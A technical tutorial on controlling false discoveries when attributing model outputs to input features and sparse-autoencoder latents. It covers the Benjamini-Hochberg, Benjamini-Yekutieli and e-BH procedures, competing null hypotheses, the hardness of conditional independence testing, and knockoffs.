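# Attributing Model Outputs to Input Features and Learned Latents with False Discovery Control

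## False discoveries and how their rate is defined

Feature attribution tries to trace a machine-learning model's output, or an outcome the model should predict, back to particular inputs or internal quantities. The result is usually a list, such as words in the prompt, genes, or directions inside the network. False discovery control puts a statistical bound on how much of that list is wrong. The methods come from multiple testing, a branch of statistics long used in clinical trials and genetics, where researchers also ask many questions of one dataset and report the answers that look interesting.

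The response Y is the quantity to be explained. It may be an outside label, such as whether a film review is favourable, or the model's own output, such as the probability it assigns to the next word. A feature Xⱼ is a variable that may help explain Y.

Testing many features without correction can produce many false positives. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) studied 32,768 internal features at one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and asked which of them carry information about the sentiment of film reviews (an outside label). If none did, and a researcher tested them all and kept every feature with a p-value of at most 0.05, the expected number kept would be 0.05 × 32,768, or about 1,638, all of them false positives. This holds even if the tests are not independent, because expectations add either way. Enkhbayar avoided this problem by testing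 only the 512 most active features and applying a method with error control. Without that control, even 512 tests would yield an expected 26 or so false positives if none of the features carried sentiment information.

### Activations, sparse autoencoders and latents

Some candidates are input features, such as the columns of a table, the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt. Others are built from a neural network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from the layer before it. In a language model, every layer has a long vector of activations for each position in the text. Individual neurons, the coordinates of this vector, make poor candidates because one neuron often responds in several unrelated contexts. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that this happens because networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction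 in activation space.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a code z with many more coordinates than x has. Its decoder rewrites x as a weighted sum of directions, z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with one direction for each coordinate of the code. In the basic version, training minimizes the average over many activations of

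‖x − decoder(encoder(x))‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term penalizes a bad reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, penalizes each coordinate in proportion to its size, so that most coordinates are zero on any given input, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Each coordinate of the code is a latent. Many latents seem to track something a person can name, such as a particular word or a grammatical construction, but they differ a great deal in how often they fire. Among the latents that Enkhbayar selected, one was active on 74% of the inputs and another on about 5%.

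After training an SAE, researchers must still find the few latents relevant to the behaviour they are studying. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes the usual practice of ranking latents by how their activations vary with the behaviour across ordinary prompts, using correlations, differences between class means or a separate test for each latent. The 32,768 comparisons come from this ranking.

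### The error rates

A feature is null if the stated hypothesis of no dependence is true for it. This hypothesis can take several forms. Under the conditional null, for example, the response is independent of the feature given all the other candidate features. The error rates below apply to whichever hypothesis the researcher has stated. A p-value is a number that, for a null feature, has probability at most u of being less than or equal to u, for any u between 0 and 1. Small p-values are therefore evidence against the null.

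Suppose a procedure selects R features, of which an unknown number V are null. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is V/R, or zero when R = 0. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP over repetitions of the study. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that V is at least 1, so one error among five hundred selected features counts the same as five hundred errors. Power is the expected share of the non-null features that the procedure selects.

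*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the FDR because controlling the FWER reduced power too much, and many researchers were skipping correction altogether. One of its examples is screening chemicals for possible drugs, where a few false leads do little harm but too large a fraction of them burdens the follow-up experiments. Screening latents before running more demanding interventions is similar. The FDR equals the FWER when every feature is null, because any non-empty list then has an FDP of 1. Otherwise the FDR is at most the FWER, since the FDP never exceeds 1 and is zero whenever V is zero. Any procedure that controls the FWER therefore also controls the FDR.

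An FDR of 10% means that the fraction of false discoveries in a procedure's lists averages 10% over new data sets. The fraction in any single list can be higher. For example, a procedure that returns a flawless list nine times out of ten and only false discoveries the tenth time has an FDR of exactly 10%. Enkhbayar selects 129 latents at a target of 10% and suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", but no FDR guarantee supports that claim, even when all of its assumptions hold. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2015) makes the weaker claim that, "roughly speaking", we should expect at most 10 of 100 discoveries at the 10% level to be false. This is still loose, because the FDR is an average over lists of every length and does not separately bound the errors in lists of 100.

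The FDP of a single list can differ noticeably from the FDR, which is an average. In a simulation with 1,000 hypotheses and a target of 5%, *FDR control with adaptive procedures and FDR monotonicity* (2009) reports that an oracle procedure with an FDR of about 5% had an FDP above 5% in roughly half of the runs. Strong correlation makes the FDP more variable, as *Simultaneous high-probability bounds on the false discovery proportion* (2018) points out. If twenty latents fire on nearly the same texts, one chance pattern in the labels can add all twenty to the list as false discoveries.

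Benjamini and Hochberg would have preferred to control the FDP in every realization, but they explained that this is impossible because, if all features are null, a single selection makes the FDP 1. *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* develops a workable intermediate requirement, that the FDP exceed a chosen γ with probability at most α. A researcher could apply that guarantee to a single list with some confidence. Most of the methods for attribution control only the FDR.

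### From p-values to a list

The oldest correction, Bonferroni's, selects a feature if its p-value is at most α/m, where m is the number of features tested. The chance of making at least one false selection is at most m × α/m = α, however the tests depend on each other. For 32,768 latents and α = 0.05, the cut-off is about 0.0000015.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) controls the FDR at a target q as follows.

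1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍ₘ₎.
2. Find the largest k for which p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m.
3. Select the features with the k smallest p-values. If no k qualifies, select nothing.

With a p-value cut-off of t, the expected number of null features that pass is at most mt. If R(t) features pass in total, mt/R(t) is a cautious estimate of the share that are false discoveries. BH uses the largest cut-off at which this estimate is at most q.

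Here are ten made-up p-values, with both error targets set at 0.10. The BY column is for a stricter version of BH, explained below.

| k | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | BH cut-off | BY cut-off | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0034 | all three |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.0068 | Bonferroni, BH |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.0102 | BH |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.0137 | BH |
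| 5 | 0.047 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.0171 | BH |
| 6 | 0.070 | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.0205 | none |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.010 | 0.070 | 0.0239 | none |
| 8 | 0.380 | 0.010 | 0.080 | 0.0273 | none |
| 9 | 0.640 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.0307 | none |
| 10 | 0.890 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.0341 | none |

Bonferroni selects two features and BH selects five. BH includes the fourth feature even though its p-value misses its own cut-off, because the fifth p-value meets its cut-off and BH uses the largest k for which this happens. With a cut-off of 0.047, the estimate is 10 × 0.047 / 5, or 9.4%. Raising the cut-off to 0.070 to admit the sixth feature increases the estimate to 11.7%. In Benjamini and Hochberg's own example, a heart-attack trial with 15 comparisons, Bonferroni at 0.05 rejected three hypotheses, while BH also rejected a fourth, which concerned the reduction in mortality.

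### When the Benjamini-Hochberg bound holds

The proof for independent p-values is short, and *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives a version that shows exactly where independence is used. A null feature j contributes 1/R to the FDP if BH selects it and 0 otherwise. If BH selects j, lowering pⱼ to 0 would not change the number of selections, so R can be replaced by the count that BH would give with pⱼ set to 0. That count depends only on the other p-values. If it equals r, BH selects j when pⱼ ≤ rq/m. By independence, this has probability at most rq/m, so the expected contribution is at most (rq/m) × (1/r) = q/m. Summing over the m₀ null features gives an FDR of at most qm₀/m.

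If the p-values are dependent, the count r may carry information about pⱼ, and the step fails. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved that the same bound holds under a form of positive dependence called PRDS (positive regression dependence on a subset). Roughly, a smaller p-value at a null feature must never make larger p-values elsewhere more likely. One-sided tests on jointly normal statistics satisfy this if each null statistic has a non-negative correlation with every other statistic. PRDS is sufficient but far from necessary. Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, notes that BH appears to be valid in practice for many important distributions that violate it.

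This is somewhat reassuring for latents, but it isn't proof. All the latents of an SAE are functions of the same activations, and some may well tend to fire in place of others, a kind of negative association that can violate PRDS.

The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction (BY) controls the FDR under any dependence by running BH with q divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. This divisor grows like the logarithm of m. It is 2.9 for ten features and about 11 for 32,768, where a target of 10% becomes 0.9%. In the table, BY keeps only one feature, fewer than Bonferroni, which also allows any dependence and controls the stricter error rate. BY is worth using only when many features are non-null. Wang notes that nobody can improve its bound in general, though Benjamini and Yekutieli describe the joint distribution that attains a closely related bound as "quite bizarre" and rare in practice.

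BH is also stricter than it needs to be when some features are non-null, because its FDR is then bounded by qm₀/m, which is below q. Goeman's closed BH uses this slack, is valid under PRDS, and never selects fewer features than BH. On one data set of 4,919 hypotheses, with a target FDR of 5%, it increased the number of rejections from 1,340 to 1,412.

### E-values

An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value under the null is at most 1. Large e-values are evidence against the null because, by Markov's inequality, an e-value reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20 if the null is true. A likelihood ratio against a fully specified null is an e-value. If the null hypothesis is that several non-negative measurements each have a mean of at most μ, their average divided by μ is also an e-value, even if the measurements depend on one another.

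*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) introduces e-BH, the counterpart of BH for e-values. e-BH sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th is at least m/(kq), and selects the features with the k largest. This is equivalent to running BH on the reciprocals of the e-values, which are valid p-values, yet it controls the FDR under arbitrary dependence with no logarithmic penalty.

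If e-BH selects R features, each selected feature has an e-value Eⱼ of at least m/(Rq), so 1/R ≤ qEⱼ/m. The FDP is the sum of 1/R over the selected null features, so it is at most the sum of qEⱼ/m over all m₀ null features. Each Eⱼ in that sum has an expected value of at most 1, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values however the terms depend on each other. The FDR is therefore at most qm₀/m. The proof for BH needed the probability of an event involving both pⱼ and the number of selections, whereas here we eliminate the random number R before taking an expectation.

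e-BH gives up some power. A p-value can be turned into an e-value, for instance by taking 1/√p − 1, but for the ten p-values above the largest result is about 31. e-BH selects nothing, because it would need, for example, one e-value of at least 100, two of at least 50, or five of at least 20. Wang and Ramdas recommend e-values when they arise directly or when the model behind the p-values isn't trusted, and accept that p-values usually give more power when that model is right. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that e-BH often runs at an FDR far below its target. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (2025) introduced *closed* versions of both e-BH and BY that dominate the originals.

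### Why an attribution score is not enough

All of these procedures start from a p-value or an e-value for each feature, but interpretability tools usually produce other kinds of scores. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one feature moves slightly. A Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding a feature, taken over all orders in which the features could be added. A probe is a simple model fitted to predict a label from activations, and its weights measure how much the prediction depends on each activation. These scores can rank features, but a researcher who keeps the top 50 gets 50 features even if none of them matters.

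Choosing a cut-off with a known error rate requires knowing how large the score tends to be for a null feature. That depends on the sample size, the noise, the fitting method and the correlations among the features, so a probe weight of 0.3 may be unusual in one study and common in another. Gradients and exact Shapley values have no sampling error for a fixed model and input, so it is unclear what a false discovery would be until someone states a null hypothesis about a population of inputs or models. A plausible-looking attribution does not remove the need for such a test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that saliency maps, which display gradients over an image, can still look plausible after a network's weights are randomized.

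A score can still be used to build a test. Guo and colleagues use a feature-importance method that tests each latent, and they apply BH to the p-values separately for each task. Barber and Candès start from a score with no known null distribution, the point at which a feature enters a penalized regression. They calibrate it by computing the same score for a synthetic copy of each feature.

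## What it means for an output to depend on a feature

"The output does not depend on this feature" has at least five meanings, and a feature can be null in one sense but not in another. Two methods can therefore give different results for the same feature without either being wrong.

### Five null hypotheses

X₋ⱼ denotes all the candidate features except Xⱼ, f is a fixed trained model, and A ⊥ B means that A and B are independent.

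1. Marginal null: Y ⊥ Xⱼ. The feature on its own carries no information about the response.
2. Conditional null: Y ⊥ Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ. Someone who already knows all the other candidates learns nothing more about the response from this one.
3. Model null: f(xⱼ, x₋ⱼ) = f(x′ⱼ, x₋ⱼ) for all xⱼ, x′ⱼ and x₋ⱼ. Changing the feature alone never changes the model's output.
4. Loss null: R(X₋ⱼ) = R(X), where R is the lowest expected loss that any model can achieve when predicting Y from the features in brackets. Withholding the feature costs no accuracy.
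5. Intervention null: f(X^Δ) = f(X) with probability 1, where X^Δ is the input, or the vector of activations, after a specified edit Δ. An example of an edit is setting the feature to zero.

The marginal, conditional and loss nulls are about the population the data come from. Salem (2026), in *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test*, stresses that the conditional null does not refer to any particular predictive model. The model and intervention nulls are about f, and whether they hold does not depend on the label.

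Most work on controlled selection targets the conditional null. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) motivates this choice through the Markov blanket, the smallest set of features given which the response is independent of all the others. Under mild conditions this set is unique and contains exactly the features for which the conditional null is false.

### Four cases that separate them

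In each case below, Y is an outside label, and the table shows whether each null is true for X₁. The intervention flips the coin in the XOR case and sets X₁ to zero in the others.

| Case | Label Y | Model f | Marginal | Conditional | Model | Loss | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two fair coins | X₁ XOR X₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | true | false | false | false | false |
| Exact copies, X₁ = X₂ | X₁ + noise | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | false | true | false | true | false |
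| Useful but ignored | X₁ + X₂ + noise | x₂ | false | false | true | false | true |
| Used but useless | X₂ + noise | x₂ + x₁/2 | true | true | false | true | false |

In the last two rows X₁ and X₂ are independent.

Let Y be the XOR of two independent fair coins, X₁ and X₂, so that Y is 1 when exactly one coin is 1. If X₁ = 1, Y is still 1 half the time, so neither coin alone helps predict Y, though the two together determine it. A researcher who tests features one at a time against the label will miss such a pair at any sample size. When features are independent of one another, any feature that satisfies the conditional null also satisfies the marginal null, but the converse can fail. XOR is therefore a counterexample to the remark by Candès and colleagues that the two hypotheses coincide under independence. Tests of the conditional null can find the pair. Salem simulated five normally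 distributed features, with a label equal to the XOR of the signs of two of them, and the test detected both in all five repetitions with no false rejections among the other three.

If two features that predict the label Y are exact copies, neither adds anything once the other is known. The conditional null is therefore true for both, and a perfect method for testing it selects neither, so an empty list doesn't mean that nothing predicts Y. The Markov blanket is also not unique here, because it can include either copy. More generally, if the other features determine Xⱼ exactly, the conditional null is true for Xⱼ whatever Y is. This could be a serious problem for SAE latents, which are all functions of one activation vector with far fewer coordinates than there are latents.

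Near-copies are more common than exact ones. Suppose that X₁ has variance 1, Y = X₁ + noise, and X₂ is X₁ plus an independent error with variance 0.01. The conditional null is now false for X₁, but leaving X₁ out raises the best achievable squared error by only about 0.01. Such a feature is easy to mistake for a null one. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) simulates a response Y = X₄ + X₅ + X₄X₅ + noise, where X₄ is a noisy copy of X₃, and describes only X₅ as conditionally associated with Y. By the paper's own definition X₄ is too, since Y still varies with X₄ when X₃ is known. However, leaving out X₄ raises the squared error at most about a tenth as much as leaving out X₅ does.

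Salem also simulated outputs that nearly copy a feature. With Y = X₁ + noise, the test detected X₁ in all five repetitions and rejected two of the twenty true nulls. With so few tests, that 10% rate is hardly distinguishable from the nominal 5%. With Y = sin(X₁) + noise, the test never detected X₁.

One remedy is to test groups. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) clusters strongly correlated units of a network and tests whether a cluster C carries information about the response given the rest of the layer. The null hypothesis is Y ⊥ X_C | X₋C. This null is false for the pair of exact copies {X₁, X₂}, so a test can detect the pair even though it cannot detect either member alone.

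Using marginal p-values for conditional claims leads to false discoveries. Suppose one feature drives the label and twenty others are noisy copies of it. With enough data, a marginal screen selects all 21. Every selection is correct under the marginal null, but 20 are false discoveries under the conditional null. Applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the marginal p-values does not prevent this.

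### Where the loss and conditional nulls part

The conditional and loss columns of the table agree, but they can differ in other cases. If the conditional null is true, the loss null is also true, because a feature with no further information cannot improve a prediction. Whether the converse holds depends on the loss.

With cross-entropy loss, which scores the probability that a model assigns to the true label, R(X₋ⱼ) − R(X) equals the conditional mutual information between Y and Xⱼ given X₋ⱼ. This quantity is zero exactly when the conditional null is true. With squared error, the best prediction is the conditional mean, and

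R(X₋ⱼ) − R(X) = E[(E[Y | X] − E[Y | X₋ⱼ])²].

This is zero whenever the feature leaves the mean of Y unchanged. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which X₂ sets the mean of Y and X₁ sets only its spread. The conditional null is false for X₁, yet f(x) = x₂ has the lowest possible squared error without using X₁. A null result from a squared-error test is therefore weaker evidence of independence than one from a cross-entropy test, even with unlimited data.

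These identities also assume the best possible predictors. In practice, researchers often keep one trained model and scramble the feature instead, so the result depends on how they scramble it. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on software for such measures, notes that they quantify reliance under a particular removal scheme, not dependence in general. In another example from Ewald and colleagues, X₁ and X₂ are exact copies, Y is independent of both, and the model is f(x) = x₁ − x₂. On the original data, the prediction is always zero and the expected squared error is 1. Shuffling only X₁ breaks the match between the copies and raises the error to 3. The permutation-based importance of X₁ would therefore be high even though X₁ is independent of Y.

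Something similar happened in their five-feature simulation. A linear model with interactions explained 99.7% of the variance on test data, but it included the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, where X₁ and X₂ were nearly identical and unrelated to Y. The term cancelled on ordinary data, but permuting either feature broke the match between them, so permutation importance flagged both. Replacing X₁ with a draw from its distribution given the other features would have avoided this by preserving its match with X₂.

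### Where the model and intervention nulls part

If an edit changes only Xⱼ and the model null is true, the intervention null is also true. But the model may vary with a feature without responding to a particular edit. For SAE latents, zero-ablation subtracts the latent's contribution zⱼdⱼ from the activations, while steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction dⱼ. If a latent never fires on the prompts in a study, zero-ablating it changes nothing, but steering along its direction may change the output substantially. Mean-ablation sets the latent to a reference average, so it has no effect if the latent always equals that average, even if the model relies on it heavily. A complete intervention null specifies the edit, the positions in the text where it applies, and the population of prompts.

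Averaging over prompts also weakens the null hypothesis. In the XOR case, flipping X₁ changes the output on every input, but the output goes from 0 to 1 as often as from 1 to 0, so the mean change is zero and a test of the mean effect would miss the dependence. A test of the mean absolute change would detect it.

### Explaining a label and explaining a model

The table's last two rows show most clearly how explaining a label differs from explaining a model. In the third row, the model ignores a feature that predicts the label. In the fourth, it uses a feature that is useless for predicting the label. Someone studying the disease, language or market that produced the labels would count only the third row's feature as a discovery, while someone auditing the model would count only the fourth's.

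*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2019) gives an example of the risk in confusing the features a model uses with the features that drive the real outcome. A model recommends a cancer treatment, and an oncologist receives a list of genes said to explain the recommendation. Because expression levels are highly correlated across genes, the list may include genes that drive the cancer but that the model never used. The oncologist may then trust the model in the mistaken belief that it relied on those genes.

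Shapley values require the same choice, because computing one means evaluating the model with some features missing. A researcher can fill in the missing features from their distribution given the known ones (the observational version) or from their overall distribution (the interventional version). Suppose X₁ and X₂ are exact copies with mean zero, and f(x) = x₁. In the observational version, knowing X₂ alone gives a prediction of x₂, which equals x₁, so the two features share the credit equally, x₁/2 each. In the interventional version, X₁ receives x₁ and X₂ receives zero. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither version is right in general and that the choice depends on whether a researcher wants to be true to the model or to the data.

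A third kind of claim applies to a network's internal units. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a language model's refusals as an example. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If editing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that the edit changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they have found the only mechanism or that the effect extends to new kinds of prompts. A conditional test supports only a claim of decodability, however well it controls errors. Guo and colleagues prove that such observational evidence does not, in general, identify the effect of an intervention.

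The choice of unit score can blur these distinctions. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* tests activations to find units that encode information about the response. It also tests relevance scores, which trace the model's output back through its units, to find the units the model relies on. But the response in both tests is an outside measurement, the activity of a stretch of DNA. A rejection with relevance scores shows that the model's use of the unit carries information about that measurement, but not how removing the unit would affect the output.

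### Why no dependence at all is the wrong null for a network

Burns and colleagues point out why the tools for explaining a label fail on a dense network when Y is set to f(X). With the other features fixed at some value x₋ⱼ, the output f(Xⱼ, x₋ⱼ) is a function of Xⱼ alone, so it is independent of Xⱼ only if it is constant. When Y = f(X), the conditional null is therefore the model null, restricted to the values that Xⱼ can take alongside x₋ⱼ.

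In a dense network, every input feeds every unit of the first layer, each with its own weight. The output can be independent of Xⱼ only if all of Xⱼ's weights are exactly zero or their effects cancel exactly. Ordinary training almost never produces either, so the null is false for every feature except in special cases, though the effect may be only in the sixth decimal place. The exceptions include words that come after the position where a language model makes its prediction, exact copies of other features, and latents that never fire. The output may also be constant if it is the predicted class instead of a probability.

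If no feature is null, the number of false discoveries V is zero for every possible list, so even a procedure that selects every feature has an FDR of exactly zero. The FDR guarantee then holds but does not help distinguish important features from negligible ones. More data makes this problem worse, because a test with enough power will eventually select every feature.

A minimum effect size fixes this. Let X̃ⱼ be a random replacement for the feature and choose a threshold δ > 0. The null becomes

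E|f(X) − f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ)| ≤ δ.

With δ = 0.01 and a probability as the output, a feature is null if replacing it changes the probability by at most one percentage point on average. Many features can satisfy this, and more data makes them easier to distinguish from the rest. The researcher has to choose δ and the distribution of X̃ⱼ for substantive reasons before seeing the results, and the test has to remain valid for features whose effect is exactly δ. A t-test of whether the effect is zero does not meet this last requirement.

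The distribution of X̃ⱼ matters because an unrealistic replacement can create inputs unlike any in training. If x₁ and x₂ are exact copies, the models x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 agree on every input that can occur and differ only on inputs where the copies disagree. Burns and colleagues recommend replacements that keep the whole input within the range of real data. They also change the null hypothesis, testing whether the observed output for a given input is unusually large compared with the outputs after redrawing the feature from an uninformative distribution. This null can be true even for a dense network, because the network may respond a little to every redraw without the observed output being unusually large.

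An outside label offers another way out. Keep f fixed, draw X̃ⱼ from the distribution of Xⱼ given X₋ⱼ without looking at Y, and test

E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] ≤ E[L(Y, f(X))],

where L is the loss. If Y ⊥ Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ, then (X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ, Y) has the same joint distribution as (Xⱼ, X₋ⱼ, Y), and the two expected losses are equal however strongly the model uses the feature. In the fourth row of the table, this null is true for X₁ although f contains x₁/2. The researcher gets a null that can be true but gives up the question of whether the model uses the feature. Replacing Y with f(X) here would bring the old problem back, since under squared error, for example, the loss would be zero on the right and positive on the left for any feature that the output varies with.

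### Why nobody can test the conditional null without assumptions

When Y is an outside label, the conditional null can be true for some features and false for others, but it is still surprisingly hard to test. Shah and Peters (2018) proved a theorem about this difficulty in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. The theorem considers all distributions of (X, Y, Z) that have a joint density, where X is the feature under test, Z the other features and Y the response. It applies to any sample size n and any level α between 0 and 1.

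*If a test rejects with probability at most α under every such distribution with X ⊥ Y | Z, then it also rejects with probability at most α under every such distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z.*

The theorem covers randomized tests and holds even when all the variables stay within a fixed, bounded range. Under it, no valid test has more power than one that ignores the data and rejects at random with probability α. Valid tests of marginal independence can have more power than that, because shuffling the values of Y shows how any statistic behaves under the null.

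In the proof, Shah and Peters hide the feature X in the far digits of Z. They use binary digits, but decimals work just as well. Suppose that, for one data point, Z = 0.48173902 and X = 0.36, both rounded. Attaching the digits of X to the end of Z gives Z′ = 0.4817390236, which replaces Z. The two differ by less than one part in ten million. But anyone who knows Z′ exactly can read X off its last digits, so X adds no information about Y once Z′ is known, and the conditional null is true. Adding noise small enough to leave the hidden digits readable gives the new variables a density.

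If a test has power above α against some dependent distribution, we can hide X far enough down the digits that samples from the new null distribution are almost identical to samples from the dependent one. The test rejects almost as often on these null samples, so its rejection rate still exceeds α and it is not valid. This argument is nearly complete if the set of samples that the test rejects is a finite union of boxes, because tiny shifts rarely carry a sample across a boundary. For more complicated sets, Shah and Peters approximate the set with boxes and consider many ways of hiding X, at least one of which puts little probability on the samples where the approximation is wrong.

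A dependent distribution need not be close to a null one in the usual statistical sense. Shah and Peters give an example that differs from every bounded null distribution by at least 1/24 in the probability of some event. A researcher who knew where the digits were hidden could look for them there, but n samples are not enough to look everywhere.

The theorem needs Z to be continuous, though X and Y can be discrete. If Z takes only a few values, a researcher can test for ordinary independence within each value and combine the results. This rarely helps with neural networks. Computers store activations with finite precision, so Z is technically discrete, but a vector of thousands of activations hardly ever repeats, and a group with one data point contains no information about dependence. SAE latents do not have a joint density either, since most are exactly zero on most inputs. *Local permutation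 tests for conditional independence* (2026) cites a later, similar result for variables that are not purely continuous. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) reports that collecting more data until the answer is clear does not remove the difficulty either.

Real features are probably not hidden in the tenth decimal place, but a milder version of the problem is common. If X and Y both depend on Z in a complicated way and a regression misses part of that dependence, the residuals of X and Y will be correlated, and the test will falsely detect conditional dependence. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) traces the difficulty for an important family of tests entirely to estimating the averages of X and Y (or of functions of them) given Z. If those averages were known, a valid test with power would be easy to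 build.

Part of the theorem does not apply to tests with a weaker guarantee, called pointwise asymptotic level α. A test has this guarantee if, for each fixed null distribution, its error rate eventually falls to α or below as the sample grows. The sample size required may vary across distributions without an upper limit. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, shows that some of these tests have limiting power above α against every alternative. One such test computes an estimate Δ̂ of a measure of conditional dependence Δ, which is zero only under the null, and rejects with probability α + (1 − α) × min(1, Δ̂/δ) for a chosen δ. Its power tends to 1 whenever Δ is at least δ. However, no test with pointwise asymptotic level α can have limiting power that exceeds α by a fixed margin against all alternatives. At any actual sample size, the error rate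 may also be far above α for some null distribution.

Sutherland compares this with the t-test for a zero mean, which also has only pointwise level if we assume nothing beyond a finite variance. The comparison makes the hardness theorem less alarming, since scientists use t-tests every day. But t-tests are trustworthy because their users usually know roughly what their data look like, and few people know that much about the joint distribution of thousands of latents.

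### What each method assumes instead

To build a useful test of the conditional null, the researcher has to rule out some null distributions in advance. The main ways of doing this differ in what the researcher needs to know.

Candès and colleagues assume that the joint distribution of the features is known and place no restriction on how the response depends on them. They say this will "shift the burden of knowledge" from the response to the features. Assuming a known feature distribution makes most sense when researchers control the features, as in genetic crosses, or have a great deal of unlabelled data. Digits of X hidden in Z then cause no problem, because anyone who knows the distribution of X given Z knows about them. For language models, unlabelled text is easy to obtain, but the distribution to be learned from it may have thousands of dimensions.

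Another option is to assume that regressions can estimate the relevant averages accurately enough. For example, the generalized covariance measure of Shah and Peters requires the product of the errors from regressing X on Z and Y on Z to shrink quickly enough. Other researchers assume that the distribution of X and Y changes smoothly with Z. This rules out hiding X in the far digits, which would make that distribution jump wildly as Z changes. Assuming a known shape can also work, such as the monotone relationships in *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025).

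Methods based on mirror statistics assume symmetry, meaning that for a null feature, estimation error is as likely to push the statistic up as down. The number of large negative values then estimates the number of null features among the large positive ones. The symmetry can fail if the model that produced the estimates is badly misspecified.

Controlled interventions avoid the conditional null. A researcher who edits a latent and reruns the network knows exactly what changed, and doesn't need to know how that latent varies with the others. They can also run the same prompt with and without the edit, which is impossible with a patient or a film review. The remaining statistical assumption is that the tested prompts fairly represent the prompts the claim is about. The claim covers only the edits the researcher made.

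## Knockoffs as controls for each feature

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that works like a negative control in an experiment. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but the researcher generates it without using the response. Any importance it receives in a fitted model therefore comes from chance or from its correlation with other features, and a null feature should score no better than its knockoff. Below, Y is an outside label or measurement unless stated otherwise, and the null is the conditional null.

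Copies made by shuffling the rows of the data are poor controls, though they are easier to make than knockoffs. Barber and Candès simulated 300 samples of 100 features, with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, and let 30 of the features affect the response. Using the same shuffle for every feature keeps the correlations among the copies but removes those between copies and originals. The 70 null features were correlated with the 30 real signals, so many of them entered the regression early, while the shuffled copies entered late and made the null features look important by comparison. At a target FDR of 20%, the actual FDR was 45.6% with shuffled copies and 12.3% with knockoffs.

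### The two conditions

Candès and colleagues define knockoffs X̃ = (X̃₁, …, X̃ₚ) for the features X = (X₁, …, Xₚ) by two conditions.

1. For any set of features, swapping each feature in the set with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all 2p variables unchanged.
2. X̃ ⊥ Y | X. This holds automatically if the researcher builds the knockoffs without looking at Y.

With three features, for example, (X₁, X₂, X₃, X̃₁, X̃₂, X̃₃) must have the same distribution as (X₁, X̃₂, X̃₃, X̃₁, X₂, X₃). X̃₁ therefore has the same correlation with X₂ as X₁ does. The conditions don't fix the correlation between X₁ and X̃₁. Exact copies of the features satisfy both conditions, but they are useless because no feature can then score higher than its knockoff. If the features are independent of one another, a fresh independent draw of each works, and this is the ideal case.

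### Building knockoffs for normally distributed features

Suppose that X is jointly normal with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and that every feature has variance 1. The researcher chooses a number sⱼ ≥ 0 for each feature and draws the knockoffs from a normal distribution with

mean X − XΣ⁻¹diag(s) and covariance 2diag(s) − diag(s)Σ⁻¹diag(s),

where diag(s) is the diagonal matrix with s₁, …, sₚ on its diagonal. The knockoffs then have covariance Σ among themselves and Σ − diag(s) with the originals. The second matrix differs from Σ only on the diagonal, so the correlation between Xⱼ and X̃ⱼ is 1 − sⱼ and every other correlation matches the original one. Such a distribution exists only if 2Σ − diag(s) has no negative eigenvalues.

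If two features have a correlation of 0.9, the largest value of s they can share is 0.2, so each has a correlation of 0.8 with its own knockoff. The formula gives X̃₁ = 0.95X₂ − 0.05X₁ + e and X̃₂ = 0.95X₁ − 0.05X₂ + e, where the coefficients are rounded and e is a shared noise term with variance 0.19. If the features' correlation were 0.5 or less, s could be 1, and each feature would be uncorrelated with its knockoff.

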